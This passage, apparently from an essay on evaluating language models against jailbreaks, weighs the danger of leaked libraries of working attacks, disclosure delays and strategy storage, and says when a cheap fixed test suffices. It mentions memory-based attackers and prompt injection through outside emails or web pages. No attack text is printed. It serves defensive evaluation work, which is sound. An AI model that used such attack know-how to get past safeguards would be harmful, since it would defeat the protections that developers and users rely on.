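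The most dangerous product of the test is the library of working attacks, with notes on when to use them. If it leaked, a novice could benefit from thousands of attempts. MLCommons has similar worries about its fixed attacks. Goel and colleagues privately told the owners of the tested systems about the attacks and did not name the papers the attacks came from. They also recommend the computer security convention of usually giving a developer 30, 60 or 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Maple and colleagues withhold exact templates and recommend access controls for the rest.

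An evaluator can reduce the danger further by storing the strategies separately from the record of how well each one worked. A thief without that record wouldn't know which strategies to choose, and MemoAttack gained little from its skills when it chose them at random. The protection would be temporary, because the thief could rank the strategies again by trial and error. Evaluators can publish the learning curve and the number of stored strategies in each of Maple and colleagues' categories without releasing the library, because outsiders don't need it to interpret the results.

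A waiting period before publication helps much less with an open-weight model, because downloaded copies stay unpatched. In that case, the evaluators may have good reason to delete the library once they have checked the results.

### Where a cheap fixed test is enough

A developer may change a model's instructions or filters several times a week, which is too often to repeat the full protocol of attacker practice, controls and patching each time. A fixed test can show within minutes whether an update has brought back an old weakness. The full protocol makes more sense for a new model or a major change to its safeguards.

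A fixed test is also enough to reject a model. If a model gives harmful answers to a third of plain requests, an evaluator can conclude that it is unsafe for public release without using an attacker with memory. A buyer comparing 50 models can use one cheap fixed test to rule out the worst and save the budget for a few serious candidates.

Some systems face few determined attackers. A company might offer a chatbot only to its own staff, who are unlikely to spend hours on jailbreaks and could lose their jobs for it. The main concern is then that an ordinary question happens to get a harmful answer, and a one-shot test with realistic questions measures that directly. That test would no longer be adequate if the company gave the chatbot access to outside emails or web pages, because strangers could then attempt prompt injection as often as they liked.
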